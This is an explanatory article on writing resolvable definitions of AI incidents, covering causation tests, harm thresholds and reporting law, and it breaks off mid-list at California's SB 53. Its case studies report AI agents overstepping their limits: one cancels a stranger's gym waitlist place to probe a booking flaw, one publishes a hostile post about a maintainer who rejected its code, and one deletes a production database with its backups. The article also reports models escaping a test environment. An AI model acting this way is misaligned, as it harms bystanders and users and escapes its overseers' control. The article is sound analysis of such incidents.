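# Writing resolvable definitions of an AI incident when the harm is subtle

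## What an AI incident is and what makes a definition resolvable

An AI incident is an event in which an artificial intelligence system is implicated in harm. Public databases collect these events so that people can avoid repeating them, forecasters estimate how likely different totals are, and some laws require companies to report the most serious ones. Companies also use the term in their safety policies. Each of these uses requires a rule for which events count.

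A definition of an AI incident is easy to apply when a robotaxi hits a pedestrian. It is much harder to apply when the harm is small or psychological, when many people each bear a tiny share of it, or when an attacker used the AI system as a tool. In those cases, two sensible people can read the same definition and the same news story and disagree about whether an incident occurred. A definition is *resolvable* to the extent that different competent judges, given the same evidence, would apply it with the same result by a stated date.

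### A place on a waitlist

In April 2026, Andrew Bird, who works in the AI business in Melbourne, asked an AI agent to get him a spot in a gym class that fills up fast. An AI agent is a program that carries out online tasks by itself. His ran on OpenClaw, open-source software that lets people give tasks to a language model through WhatsApp, and it used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 model.

The fullest account, The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist*, draws on reporting by the Australian broadcaster ABC. The agent booked the class and found that the gym's software would let it reserve places months beyond the normal window. Bird was also fourth on a waitlist, and he asked whether the agent could move him to the top. The agent replied that it had already cancelled the first person's place, as a test of what the software allowed, so Bird was now third. He told it to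 put the person back, but it could not, because the software checked the identity of anyone making a booking or joining a waitlist, but not of anyone cancelling. The stranger would have to rejoin at the back. Bird then had the agent write to the software company about the flaw.

One person lost first place on a waitlist. The agent identified that person only by a user number, and nobody appears to have told them. It is unknown whether they would have got into the class or whether they ever noticed.

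The order of events is also in doubt. The Next Web reports that the cancellation came before Bird asked to move up. Axios, in *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026), and a BBC story that Sigmalive republished as *AI agent hacks gym to secure pilates class spot* both put the request first. The order matters for assigning blame. The security researcher Florian Roth argued that Bird had asked for something no legitimate feature could deliver, which makes the agent seem to have followed its owner's request rather than acted on its own. That argument fails if the agent cancelled the booking before Bird asked.

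There is even some doubt about whether the removal took place. The direct evidence in the press accounts is the agent's own message to its user. Bird's post from the time, *When my AI agent hacked my gym, Mythos stopped feeling theoretical*, says that the agent "could" cancel other members' reservations, but not that it did. He has since deleted the post and declined to speak to the BBC. The software company would not discuss the matter with the ABC, and Anthropic did not reply. A notice from Australia's cyber-intelligence agency, the Australian Signals Directorate, or ASD (2026), treats the removal as fact but relies on the ABC's story. The story is probably true, since the messages that the ABC quoted are specific, down to an error code, but a chat program's report of its own actions is weak evidence.

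The AI Incident Database (AIID), a public collection that human editors build from submitted reports, has logged this case as an AI incident, *Incident 1642*. The entry is based on the removal of the other gym member. It lists five harmed parties, including OpenClaw users and users of online booking systems generally, although the reports show only one person losing anything.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs another collection, the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM), which uses language models to sort news stories. AIM also labelled the event an incident, but on different grounds. The OECD's *Claude AI Agent Hacks Melbourne Gym Booking System, Cancels User's Reservation* (2026) gives machine-written reasons based on unfair access to classes beyond the normal limits, which it treats as a harm to a community. The cancelled place appears in the summary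 but not in the reasons. The reasons also say that misuse "can indirectly harm" other users, then conclude that the agent's use directly led to harm. The two collections' agreement on this label is weak evidence that they would agree on the next case.

Someone could argue on several grounds that the event was not an AI incident. They could say that losing a place in a queue is an annoyance rather than a harm. They could blame the gym's software, as the TechRadar writer Graham Barlow did, or blame Bird. They could also refuse to accept the agent's message as proof. These objections concern different parts of the definition, so answering one does not answer the others.

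### The main definitions

The AIID's current wording comes from Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*. An AI incident is an alleged "harm or near harm event", affecting people, property or the environment, in which an AI system is implicated. Three of those words carry a lot of weight:

- *Alleged* means that the database records what sources claim. Its editors do not rule on whether each claim is true.
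- *Implicated* means that the system played an important role in the chain of events. It need not be the only cause or the main one.
- *Near harm* means that the system helped set up a chain of events that could readily have ended in harm, and something outside the system stopped it. If a robot moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power, that is near harm. If the robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down, it usually isn't.

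The AIID calls a danger that has not yet produced a qualifying event an *issue*. A paper showing that a type of model is open to some theoretical attack is an issue, because nobody has carried out the attack. The cancellation part of the gym story could be an issue or an incident, depending on the account. In Bird's own account, the agent "could" remove people, so there was a security flaw but no victim, which would make it an issue. In the ABC's account there was a victim, which would make it an incident.

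The OECD's definition is longer. In Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, an AI incident is an event, a circumstance or a series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of one or more AI systems leads, directly or indirectly, to at least one of these:

- injury or other harm to people's health, which includes mental health;
- disruption of critical infrastructure;
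- a violation of human rights, or a breach of legal duties that protect fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

An *AI hazard* is an event that could plausibly lead to such harm but has not. It is the OECD's closest equivalent to the AIID's "issue", but the two terms differ on near misses, which the OECD classes as hazards and the AIID as incidents. In one of the AIID's examples, a scammer clones a voice and nearly gets the victim to transfer money before a bank employee intervenes. The AIID would count this as an incident, but under the OECD's wording it is a hazard unless the victim's fright counts as harm to health. This difference affects any comparison of totals from the two collections.

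The OECD also defines two narrower classes that are more severe than an ordinary incident. A *serious incident* involves death, serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a serious version of the other harms. Perset and Aranda modelled this definition on the wording of the European Union's AI Act, which requires serious incidents to be reported, and they leave each jurisdiction to decide what "serious" means. An *AI disaster* is a serious incident that disrupts the functioning of a community or society and may test or exceed its capacity to cope using its own resources.

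A third collection, AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies), is broader than either. It can include a rule-based benefits algorithm that few computer scientists would call AI, or a public controversy over a system that has not demonstrably hurt anyone. The gym case would fit, and no one would need to settle whether the stranger lost something that matters.

### Where the wording came from

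The AIID began as a spreadsheet in 2018, and its founders settled on "incident" as the name for what they were collecting. McGregor (2026) went through the alternatives in a talk, *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*. "Accident", "failure" and "malfunction" leave out intentional harm, such as a deepfake made to defraud. "Vulnerability", "threat" and "hazard" do not describe events, and "crash", "recall" and "catastrophe" are too specific.

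The choice can confuse readers who know aviation, which was the database's model. The AI Incident Database's *Defining an "AI Incident"* explains that in aviation an accident involves substantial damage or loss of life, while an incident only raises the risk of one. A cockpit fire that the crew puts out quickly is an incident, but it becomes an accident if it burns them. An AI incident, however, can be anything from a near miss to a mass death. According to the same page, computer scientists and philosophers have never settled what artificial intelligence is, so the database uses an "adaptive" set of criteria that grows as cases come in.

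The issue category was added two years after the database's public launch in November 2020, because editors had a backlog of reports that they could neither accept nor comfortably reject. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) describes one group of them, at least nine reports about facial recognition at Israeli checkpoints for Palestinians. No report documented a misidentification, so there was no event to record. One could argue that the system's mere existence infringes people's privacy and their right not to suffer discrimination. But one could also argue that the soldiers at the checkpoint would impose much the same harm without the cameras, in which case the AI system is not the cause. Filing the reports as issues kept them in the database without settling the argument. The OECD's later wording might well count the same facts as an incident,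 since it accepts a "circumstance" as well as an event and includes human rights violations among its harms.

The two-tier idea came from computer security, where a public catalogue lists known software weaknesses separately from the occasions when they expose someone's data. McGregor and colleagues also coined the term *variant* for a further incident that involves the same system and has similar causes and harm, so that a model which repeats one mistake a thousand times does not need a thousand hand-written entries.

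The OECD set up its expert group on AI incidents in January 2023 and published its definitions in May 2024, drawing on a survey of more than 30 existing frameworks, standards and laws. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) uses those definitions as the basis for a shared reporting form with 29 criteria. The OECD and the AIID borrowed from each other throughout. McGregor and colleagues credit the OECD's early discussions as an influence, and Perset and Aranda thank McGregor for feedback. The two bodies' definitions still differ because they wanted different things from a definition, and given this exchange, the differences are unlikely to be oversights.

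### What databases, forecasters and laws need

An incident database should have broad coverage, because missing a kind of harm that nobody was looking for is worse than wrongly including an entry, which an editor can correct. Atherton and McGregor therefore tell editors not to set the bar so high that only severe injury passes, nor so low that every software defect does. The AI Incident Database's *AI agent system developers* page lists the gym waitlist alongside a reported $6.34 billion breach of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. Such a varied collection helps people looking for patterns in how AI agents misbehave. The guide also lets editors depart from its rules when applying them strictly would make a record less accurate or less fair to the evidence, which is sensible for an archive.

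In a forecasting question, the same freedom is a defect. People stake money or reputation on the answer, so by the closing date they need one that nobody can reasonably dispute. Suppose a question that opened in September 2026 asked whether some event would meet "the AIID's criteria" by the end of the year. On 1 October, the AIID issued version 2 of its guide, which kept the core distinctions but added rules on, among other things, when a campaign and one episode within it can both have entries. A forecaster counting entries would have been betting partly on how the AIID would revise its guide.

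A law has to impose a duty that a company can recognise, from what it knows within days of the event, in time to carry it out. In the gym case it is hard to say which company could have done that. The gym's software supplier received an email about a security flaw, Anthropic supplied the model, and volunteers or firms anywhere may have written parts of the open-source agent software. None of them had any obvious way to learn that a stranger had lost a place and minded losing it. McGregor and colleagues thought their second tier would be useful here too, because a company that can file a report without conceding that an incident took place has a reason to disclose first and argue about the classification later.

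A single word in a definition can help one of these users and hurt another. The AIID's "alleged" is excellent for coverage, because editors need not wait years for a court ruling. In a reporting law, the same word would oblige companies to notify the authorities of every accusation they received. In a forecasting question, it would make the answer easy to check, but people would be predicting accusations. Changing "alleged" to "established by a final court judgment" would make the forecasting question almost impossible to dispute. It would also leave the database nearly empty, and companies would learn of their duty to report long after a report could have helped anyone.

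The OECD's phrases "directly or indirectly" and "harm to communities" are similarly broad. Perset and Aranda wanted wording that governments with different legal systems could all adopt and then narrow for themselves, so broad terms made sense. But such terms work very badly in a bet, as AIM's reasoning about the gym shows.

### The working parts of a definition

Any definition that someone must apply to real cases needs seven parts. If the author leaves one out, judges have to supply it themselves, and they will do so differently.

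| Part | What the wording must settle | In the gym case |
|---|---|---|
| Event | What counts as one occurrence, and whether a lasting state of affairs counts at all | The cancellation alone, or the early bookings too |
| AI system | Which technology qualifies, and how much of the software and people around the model belongs to it | Claude and OpenClaw, and perhaps the booking software |
| Causal link | How much the system must have contributed | The agent sent the cancellation; a missing check let it through |
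| Harm | Who must lose what, and how much | First place on a waitlist |
| Evidence | Which sources suffice, and how strong they must be | The agent's own message, quoted in the press |
| Adjudicator | Who applies the definition | An editor at the AIID, a language model at AIM |
| Deadline | By when the event must happen, the evidence appear and the ruling follow | Event in April, press reports in August |

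The general definitions concentrate on the first four parts. The AIID's one-sentence definition addresses evidence only through the word "alleged", though its guide adds that at least one source must support the essential event. The AIID's editors adjudicate. The OECD's definition names no adjudicator because the OECD expects governments to adapt the text. Neither definition has a deadline, since a database or a framework for governments doesn't need an end date. People who borrow one of these definitions for a forecast or a contract therefore have to add a deadline and say more about the evidence required and who adjudicates.

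A deadline can refer to when the event happens, when evidence of it appears, or when the judge rules, so it needs careful wording. For example, a question might ask whether an AI agent would cancel a stranger's booking before 1 July 2026. A judge ruling on 1 July would have had Bird's post, which described an ability but no victim, and would have answered no. A judge ruling in September would have had the ABC's story and an AIID entry dating the event to 30 April, and would have answered yes. Both judges could be competent, because the question did not specify whether evidence that surfaces after the closing date counts.

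### Resolvable and valid

A definition is *valid* if it captures what its users care about. Validity is separate from resolvability, and improving one can easily weaken the other.

Suppose a research group wants a yearly figure for how often AI agents harm bystanders. It counts an agent as having harmed a bystander if, at noon on 31 December, the AIID contains an entry dated that year which names an AI agent as an implicated system and someone other than its user as a harmed party. This rule is highly resolvable, because anyone with a browser can apply it, and two people who do so at the stated time should get the same number. But it is a poor measure of harm to bystanders. The gym case is counted because its user works in AI, wrote about the episode, and later talked to a journalist. If a thousand other people had agents that did the same thing but never spoke about it publicly, the thousand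 strangers who lost their places would not be counted. The figure could also rise or fall with reporters' interest in agents, even if the agents behaved exactly as before.

The opposite failure is just as common. The definition "an event in which an AI system leaves someone meaningfully worse off" is close to what most people care about, but hardly any two of them would agree on how much worse off counts as "meaningfully".

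An author can make a definition more resolvable without making it less valid by naming an adjudicator or saying which of the three dates governs, because neither change alters the harm being described. Validity suffers when the author replaces the harm with something easier to observe, such as a database entry, a lawsuit or a headline. An author who has to do this can at least state the original concern next to the replacement, so that a later reader can see how far the two have diverged.

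Better wording can settle only part of the disagreement over the gym case. Some of it comes from vague terms, and a definition could remove that part by stating whether a lost place on a waitlist counts. The dispute over whether the agent acted before or after its user's request comes from missing facts, which no definition can supply. But a definition can include a rule for deciding such cases, for instance that an event counts only if the public evidence shows each element to be more likely than not. Two judges who weigh the agent's message alike can then reach the same verdict on the gym case while both admit that they do not know what happened.

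## Deciding whether the AI system caused the harm

Most harms, like the lost place on the gym's waitlist, have more than one cause. A definition therefore has to state how large a part the AI system must have played for the event to count as an incident.

### The causal rules in use

AIID editors apply the but-for test, asking whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system. If not, the system is implicated. Atherton and McGregor accept several ways a system can be implicated: a wrong output, a failed detection, a harmful recommendation, an automated decision, an action the system carried out, or a person's deliberate use of AI to deceive or exploit someone. The test excludes events that are related to AI but that no AI system helped cause, such as when a company gathers staff data for an AI programme and the data leaks because ordinary access controls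 fail.

The OECD uses the wording "directly or indirectly leads to", as does the EU's AI Act for serious incidents. A judge applying it looks for a path from the AI system to the harm, and doesn't have to decide whether the harm would have happened without the system. This rule and the AIID's test usually admit the same events. But suppose a chatbot encourages a man to put his savings into a scam after his brother has already talked him into it. There is a path from the chatbot to the loss, so the OECD's wording could well admit the case, but the AIID's test excludes it because he would have lost the money anyway.

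Some forecasting questions can be resolved without judging what would have happened without AI. On Manifold, a site where people bet on future events, *What AI safety incidents will occur in 2025?* requires official confirmation that AI was directly involved. The question's author declined to require that the event could not have happened without AI, because that would take "unreasonable amounts of speculation". Confirmation that a car crashed while driving itself, and not because someone drove into it, would be enough. This rule is lax about causation, but its strict evidence requirement excludes nearly all small harms, since no official is going to investigate a gym waitlist. A drafter who adopts it must also name the officials whose confirmation counts.

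A stricter rule counts harm only if the AI system was its *primary* cause. The security researcher Nicholas Carlini used this rule in a question about how many deaths, or how much damage, an AI system would cause within three days. Manifold's *Thousands of deaths / billions of dollars in damage* reproduces the question. Carlini explains primary cause in terms of legal or moral fault. The collapse of a bridge designed by an AI system counts if no human reviewed the design. It does not count if an engineer who knew that the system makes mistakes reviewed the design and signed it off, because the engineer is then at fault.

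That suits Carlini's purpose, which is to learn how much damage AI systems do once people put them in charge, but it is a poor general measure of harm. If the same model made the same error in both bridges, only the one without an engineer's signature would count. A law requiring engineers to sign every AI design would reduce the total even if just as many bridges fell. "Legally or morally" also combines two tests that can give different answers. Courts hold people and companies liable, not software, so a literal reader could argue that an AI system is never legally at fault.

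Requiring fault also brings in more law than a drafter may want. The Future of Life Institute's *Who's to Blame Part 5* explains that someone who sues over an injury has to show but-for cause and also that the defendant's conduct played a big enough role to make holding the defendant responsible fair. Two judges can disagree about whether it is fair even if they agree on every fact.

Drafters can also combine these requirements. Manifold's *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses* requires that the incident be a direct consequence of what the AI did and that it would not have happened without AI. Manifold's *Will AI be directly responsible for causing an accident* requires an official investigation to find that AI was the direct cause and the primary factor, and it resolves to "no" if AI only contributed. If investigators blamed an accident on a combination of a faulty AI system,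 poor training and bad weather, it would probably not count, regardless of how many people died.

### A murder-suicide in Connecticut

In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former Yahoo executive, killed his mother and then himself. He had repeatedly told ChatGPT that his mother and others were plotting against him, and the chatbot had agreed. According to some news accounts, it had also suggested that he contact professionals.

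The OECD's *ChatGPT Reinforces Paranoia Leading to Connecticut Murder-Suicide* gives machine-written reasons for classifying more than 30 news stories about the case. In some, ChatGPT's use "directly led" to the deaths. In others, it "did not directly cause the harm" but contributed indirectly, and a few describe the same link as both direct and indirect. All of them label the case an "incident". The phrase "directly or indirectly" in the OECD's definition makes the label very stable, which is good for resolvability, but only because the causal question hardly affects the result. Readers therefore can't tell from the label how strong the link was. If the definition had required a direct link, the result would have depended on which newspaper the program read.

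The but-for test is harder to apply here because the chats are evidence of what ChatGPT wrote, but not of what Soelberg would have done without it. One judge could point to months of replies confirming that his mother was a conspirator, while another could point to his existing mental illness and suppose that he would have found confirmation elsewhere. They may also disagree because one describes the harm more specifically than the other. A judge who thinks that Soelberg would eventually have hurt somebody can still hold that he would not have killed his mother that August. The phrase "in much the same way" doesn't settle this, but a drafter can do so by stating that harm counts as the same if it is of the same kind, to the same person, and within a year.

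In *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, Edelson PC, the law firm acting for the mother's estate, calls its suit the first to accuse OpenAI of causing a homicide. A complaint only alleges that the AI system caused the harm. The AIID's editors write "allegedly" while a lawsuit is pending, and they keep the word after a settlement in which the company admits nothing. They drop it only for what a company concedes or what a court or regulator formally finds. A forecaster should plan for settlements in particular, because a settlement can end the case without establishing whether the system caused the harm.

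### A coding agent's attack on a maintainer

In February 2026, Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the Python plotting library matplotlib, rejected a code change from an AI agent called MJ Rathbun, citing a rule that contributions must come from people. The agent's account then published a post of about 1,100 words accusing him of bias and "gatekeeping". The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373* records the event but does not identify the operator or the underlying model.

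The operator later came forward, still anonymously. The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh's own account, quotes the operator as denying having ordered the post or read it beforehand. The operator had switched between models from several providers, so no single company could see everything the agent did. Shambaugh puts the odds at 75% that the agent acted without direction, 20% that the operator ordered or approved the attack, and 5% that a person was pretending to be an agent. These are the victim's own estimates, though he gives evidence for and against each possibility. The evidence for autonomy includes a 59-hour stretch of activity, day and night, reconstructed in an earlier post on The Shamblog. The agent published its attack eight hours into that stretch.

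The missing names matter little to the but-for test. On Shambaugh's figures, there is a 95% chance that an AI agent produced the post, and a judge does not need to know whose model it was. The 20% case needs some care, because an operator with a grudge could have written an attack by hand. But researching a stranger and publishing a long post about him takes a person real effort and an agent almost none, so it is doubtful that the same harm would have followed without the agent.

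The case may never resolve under Carlini's rule. Even if nobody ordered the attack, the operator may have given the agent its combative instructions, which included "Don't stand down", and then failed to supervise it. Shambaugh considers both that possibility and the possibility that the agent edited those instructions itself, but he does not divide his 75% between them. A duty to report would fail for a different reason, which is that the evidence implicates *an* AI system but no provider could tell that it was theirs. A drafter should therefore state whether the judge must identify the system or only establish that there was one.

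The affair also shows that the but-for test has no natural stopping point. Ars Technica retracted its article about the affair because the article presented AI-generated text as quotations from Shambaugh. Without MJ Rathbun's post, there would have been no article and no false quotations, so on a literal reading of the test, the agent caused those too. The AIID sensibly gave the quotations their own entry, but this depended on an editor's judgment. A written rule could produce the same result by ending the causal chain at the next independent decision to use a different AI system.

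### A warning that OpenAI did not pass on

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed two relatives at home and six people at a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then killed herself. Months earlier, OpenAI's automated systems had flagged her ChatGPT conversations about gun violence. Staff reviewed them and closed the account but did not call the police, because they saw no credible and imminent threat. She got around the ban by opening a second account (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*).

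The AI Incident Database includes the case as *Incident 1375*, and an editor's note gives the reason as the "AI-mediated flagging and escalation process". In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, however, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) rejected it. They built a set of criteria for deciding which AI incidents need an international response, tried it on ten cases, and discarded this one at the first gate, which concerns causation. They saw AI as a possible means of detecting the danger, not as part of the causal chain.

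Gomez and colleagues have the better argument about the failure to alert. The AIID does count omissions and failed detections, but here the automated system raised the flag, and people decided what to do about it. If OpenAI had never built the flagging system, there would have been no flag and no ban, and nothing suggests that the attack would have gone differently. An AI system that misses a tumour on a scan is a better example of an omission, because its task was to find tumours. A drafter could adopt the rule that an omission counts only when the AI system had the task of preventing the harm and did not perform it.

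That verdict does not settle the families' second claim. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, they also blame the "defective" design of GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI had found too flattering and agreeable, and accuse the company of aiding and abetting the shooting. If ChatGPT encouraged the attack or helped to plan it, then AI did help cause the harm. The chat history is the obvious evidence, but *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* (Weichel, 2026) reports that British Columbia's attorney general has accused OpenAI of refusing to hand it over.

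*Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town where OpenAI failed to alert police* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised for the company's failure to alert the police. The apology establishes that omission, but it does not establish that the chats contributed to the attack, or prove the lawsuits' claim that a call would have stopped it. In September 2026, OpenAI filed motions to dismiss the suits, arguing that the cases belong in British Columbia's courts. A court could rule on that argument without deciding causation.

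AIM has treated an allegation of causation as enough to meet the OECD's definition of an incident. The OECD's *OpenAI Sued Over ChatGPT's Alleged Role in Deadly Canadian School Shooting* (2026) classifies the shooting as an incident because ChatGPT's use "is alleged to have directly led to" it. The OECD's definition does not include the word "alleged", so the program applied something like the AIID's standard of evidence to the OECD's causal rule.

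The rules give these results for the three cases, with Tumbler Ridge divided into its two claims:

| Claim | But-for test | "Directly or indirectly" | Official confirmation | Primary cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's replies led Soelberg to kill | Disputed | Yes | Needs an official finding | No, the killer is at fault |
| An AI agent attacked Shambaugh | Very probably | Yes | Needs an official finding | Depends on the operator's part |
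| OpenAI's flagging system failed to prevent the shooting | No | Doubtful | The flag is confirmed, a failure is not | No |
| ChatGPT encouraged the shooting or helped to plan it | Unknown without the chats | Yes, if true | Possible, since the coroner has ordered an inquest | No, the killer is at fault |

Much of the confusion over Tumbler Ridge comes from the words "without the AI system". They could mean without the flagging software, without the chatbot's replies, or without ChatGPT as a product. Each reading compares what happened with a different hypothetical. A but-for test is much easier to apply if the definition states what the judge should imagine removed.

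### One conversation among many

All three cases have a particular event to examine. For more diffuse psychological harm, Gomez and colleagues found that the but-for question can't be answered for a single interaction. There are two separate reasons for this.

Asking whether the harm would have happened without a particular conversation can miss harm that builds up over many conversations. For example, a man might talk to a chatbot every evening for six months and end up convinced that his neighbours are spying on him. He would very likely believe this even if any one of the conversations hadn't happened, so no single conversation passes the test, but he might not believe it if none of them had. The test in the definition should therefore be whether the harm would have happened if the person had never used the system.

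That remedy does not address the other reason. People developed delusions, depression and mania long before chatbots existed. When a heavy user falls ill, the illness usually looks the same whether or not the chatbot caused it, and we cannot observe what would have happened to the user without the chatbot. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) acknowledges that the answer can be impossible to find, not just missing from press reports. It adds that similar uncertainty has not stopped aviation or computer security from running incident reporting systems.

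### The probability of causation

Where individual cases look alike, statistics about groups can still help. Let RR, the rate ratio, be the rate of harm among people exposed to the AI system divided by the rate among comparable people who were not. The usual estimate of the chance that exposure caused a given case is then:

probability of causation = (RR − 1) / RR

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10 in every 100,000 people would have a psychiatric crisis in a year without a chatbot, and that 15 do with it. RR is 1.5, and the formula gives 0.5 / 1.5, or one third, so 5 of the 15 cases are excess cases. If nothing distinguishes the 15 people from one another, each has a one-in-three chance of being one of those 5.

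Now apply the standard "more likely than not" to each person. One third is less than a half, so all 15 cases fail and the count is zero, although a third of the cases are excess. Above a doubling of the rate, the error runs the other way:

| Cases per 100,000 (10 without the chatbot) | Excess cases | Probability of causation | Cases counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 5 | 33% | 0 |
| 19 | 9 | 47% | 0 |
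| 21 | 11 | 52% | 21 |
| 30 | 20 | 67% | 30 |

A small increase in harm, from 19 cases to 21, raises the count from zero to all of the cases. The count doesn't equal the excess anywhere in the table. A forecaster betting on this total would be betting on whether the rate ratio was above or below two.

The formula gives a starting estimate for when nothing specific is known about the person. Evidence about that person can raise or lower the estimate. The chance that the chatbot caused the harm is well above one third if the chat logs show that the user first encountered the delusion in the chatbot's own reply, and below one third if medical records show that the user had the same delusion years earlier.

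The epidemiologists Sander Greenland and James Robins have objected since the late 1980s to treating this fraction as the share of cases that the exposure caused. The excess includes only cases that would not otherwise have happened in the period, but an exposure can also bring forward a case that would have happened anyway. Suppose the chatbot had no effect on whether the other ten people had a crisis that year, but caused four of them to have it in March instead of October. It then contributed to 9 of the 15 cases, or 60%, although the annual rate is still 15.

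The formula can also understate causation when the chatbot prevents some crises. If it prevented three and caused eight, the total would again be 15, and it would have caused 53% of them. In both examples the average case meets the "more likely than not" standard, although the formula gives one third. We can't tell from the rates alone which explanation is right.

The fraction is therefore best read as a minimum, and only if the comparison between the groups is fair. People who are already becoming unwell may turn to a chatbot more often than others. Chatbot users would then have a higher rate of illness even if the chatbot did nothing, and the formula would overstate its effect. A definition that relies on the formula should state which comparison supplies RR and whether bringing a harm forward counts as causing it. The definition can't ignore timing altogether, since every death would have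 happened eventually.

### Grading the claim or moving it to the group

One solution is to let reviewers record how certain a causal claim is, rather than answer yes or no. Paeth and colleagues describe a scheme for classifying AIID entries in which annotators label each technical cause "known" or "potential" and record the supporting passage and their reasoning. Later reviewers can change the label as evidence arrives. The same labels would suit causal claims about harm. In the Connecticut case, ChatGPT's agreement with the delusions would be labeled "known" and its contribution to the killing "potential". Gomez and colleagues likewise attach confidence levels to their causation gate.

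Labels such as "known" and "potential" preserve information that a yes or no loses. Judges can still disagree about where "potential" ends, and a bet or a legal duty still needs one cut-off. The labels help most when the definition ties each one to a type of evidence and states in advance which ones count. For example, "known" might require an admission, an official finding or logs that show how the system caused the harm, while "potential" might require only a documented sequence of events that makes causation plausible.

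The other repair is to make the claim about a group of users instead of one person. The probability that the chatbot caused a particular woman's crisis may never rise above one third, but with enough data and a fair comparison, it could be close to certain that the chatbot raised the rate of crises among its users from 10 to 15 per 100,000. Gomez and colleagues took a similar step with their psychological harm case, grouping interactions that were too minor to count alone and judging them as a cluster. Measuring such group-level harm is a separate problem. The drawback of a group-level claim is that it doesn't identify which five of the 15 cases were the excess ones. An author who also keeps a list of individual incidents can't simply add five to it, because some of the people on the list may be among the five.

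## Setting the smallest harm that counts

Even when an AI system clearly caused a harm, the harm may be too small to count as an incident. The smallest harm that a definition counts is its *harm threshold*. Existing thresholds range from a court filing that somebody had to correct to a billion dollars of damage.

The choice matters most for mid-sized cases like the one at PocketOS, which runs a rental management platform. A coding agent using Claude Opus 4.6 through the programming tool Cursor misread a routine task and deleted the company's live production database and all its backups in nine seconds. The outage lasted 30 hours. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, a machine-written summary of news stories, adds that customers lost reservations and records. It mentions no injuries and gives no figure for the money lost.

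### What the databases require

AIID editors look for harm that goes beyond "ordinary friction". Atherton and McGregor say that a corrected court filing, an unjustified account suspension or short-lived damage to someone's reputation may qualify. A user's annoyance or a service outage does not qualify by itself. Even thousands of complaints about a chatbot outage fall outside the database's scope unless somebody documents a consequence beyond the downtime. The PocketOS case should therefore qualify because of the lost reservations and records. It might well not have qualified if the platform had only been unreachable for 30 hours.

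This rule depends more on the kind of consequence than on its size. If 10,000 people each lose ten minutes to an outage, the total is about 1,700 hours, far more than a lawyer needs to correct a filing. But the court has a record of the filing, and an editor can identify the people who had to deal with it.

What counts as "ordinary" could also change over time. If judges come to expect invented citations in legal papers, an editor could start to treat correcting them as ordinary friction. The number of recorded incidents would then fall even if the AI systems had not improved.

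The OECD's definition of an ordinary incident covers any harm of a listed kind, however small, so a scratched car door would count. AIM labelled the PocketOS deletion an incident because it harmed property and the communities that relied on the service.

### "Serious" harm in the EU's AI Act

The definition of a serious incident in Article 3(49) of the AI Act covers deaths; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; and breaches of duties under EU law that protect fundamental rights. The OECD modelled its own class of serious incidents on this definition.

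The Act does not define "incident", and it gives no general test for "serious". The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) proposes some. Harm to health can be serious if it puts someone in hospital. A psychological disease is serious if it keeps a person from significant life activities, including day-to-day functioning. A breach of fundamental rights counts only if it interferes with them significantly and on a large scale, although the Act itself contains no such limit.

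Under the draft, property damage is serious if the owner can no longer use the property for its intended purpose, and the loss should also exceed 5% of the purchase price. On that test alone, destroying a €20 kettle is, oddly, serious harm, while €1.9 million of damage to a €40 million turbine is not. The draft lists other factors, such as the effect on people's livelihoods and whether the damage is permanent, but gives no method for weighing them against the percentage.

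The draft is also stricter about causation than the Act's phrase "directly or indirectly" suggests, because it applies a but-for test to the harm "in its concrete form".

The draft covers only Article 73, under which providers of high-risk AI systems must report serious incidents to national authorities. They have two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure, ten for a death and 15 for most other cases. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) gave August 2026 as the starting date, but the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed many of the obligations for high-risk systems. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for standalone systems and 2 August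 2028 for systems embedded in products. Article 73 will probably bind few companies, if any, before those dates.

Providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", meaning the most capable ones, already have a separate duty. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, Article 55(1)(c) requires them to track, document and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay.

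Commentators already disagree about how much this duty covers. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI told the AI Office. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue that the Act made this event reportable but may not cover future ones. In *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, Hennis (2026) argues that the company may have reported more than the Act required. A company that is unsure can report anyway, and the Commission has made reporting less risky by stating that a report does not admit wrongdoing.

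### California and New York

California's SB 53 relies on numbers and on physical injury. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The statute covers *frontier models*, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text, under which a developer must report a *critical safety incident* within 15 days of discovering it. Any of these events qualifies:

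- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that training produces and that make the model work), changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury;
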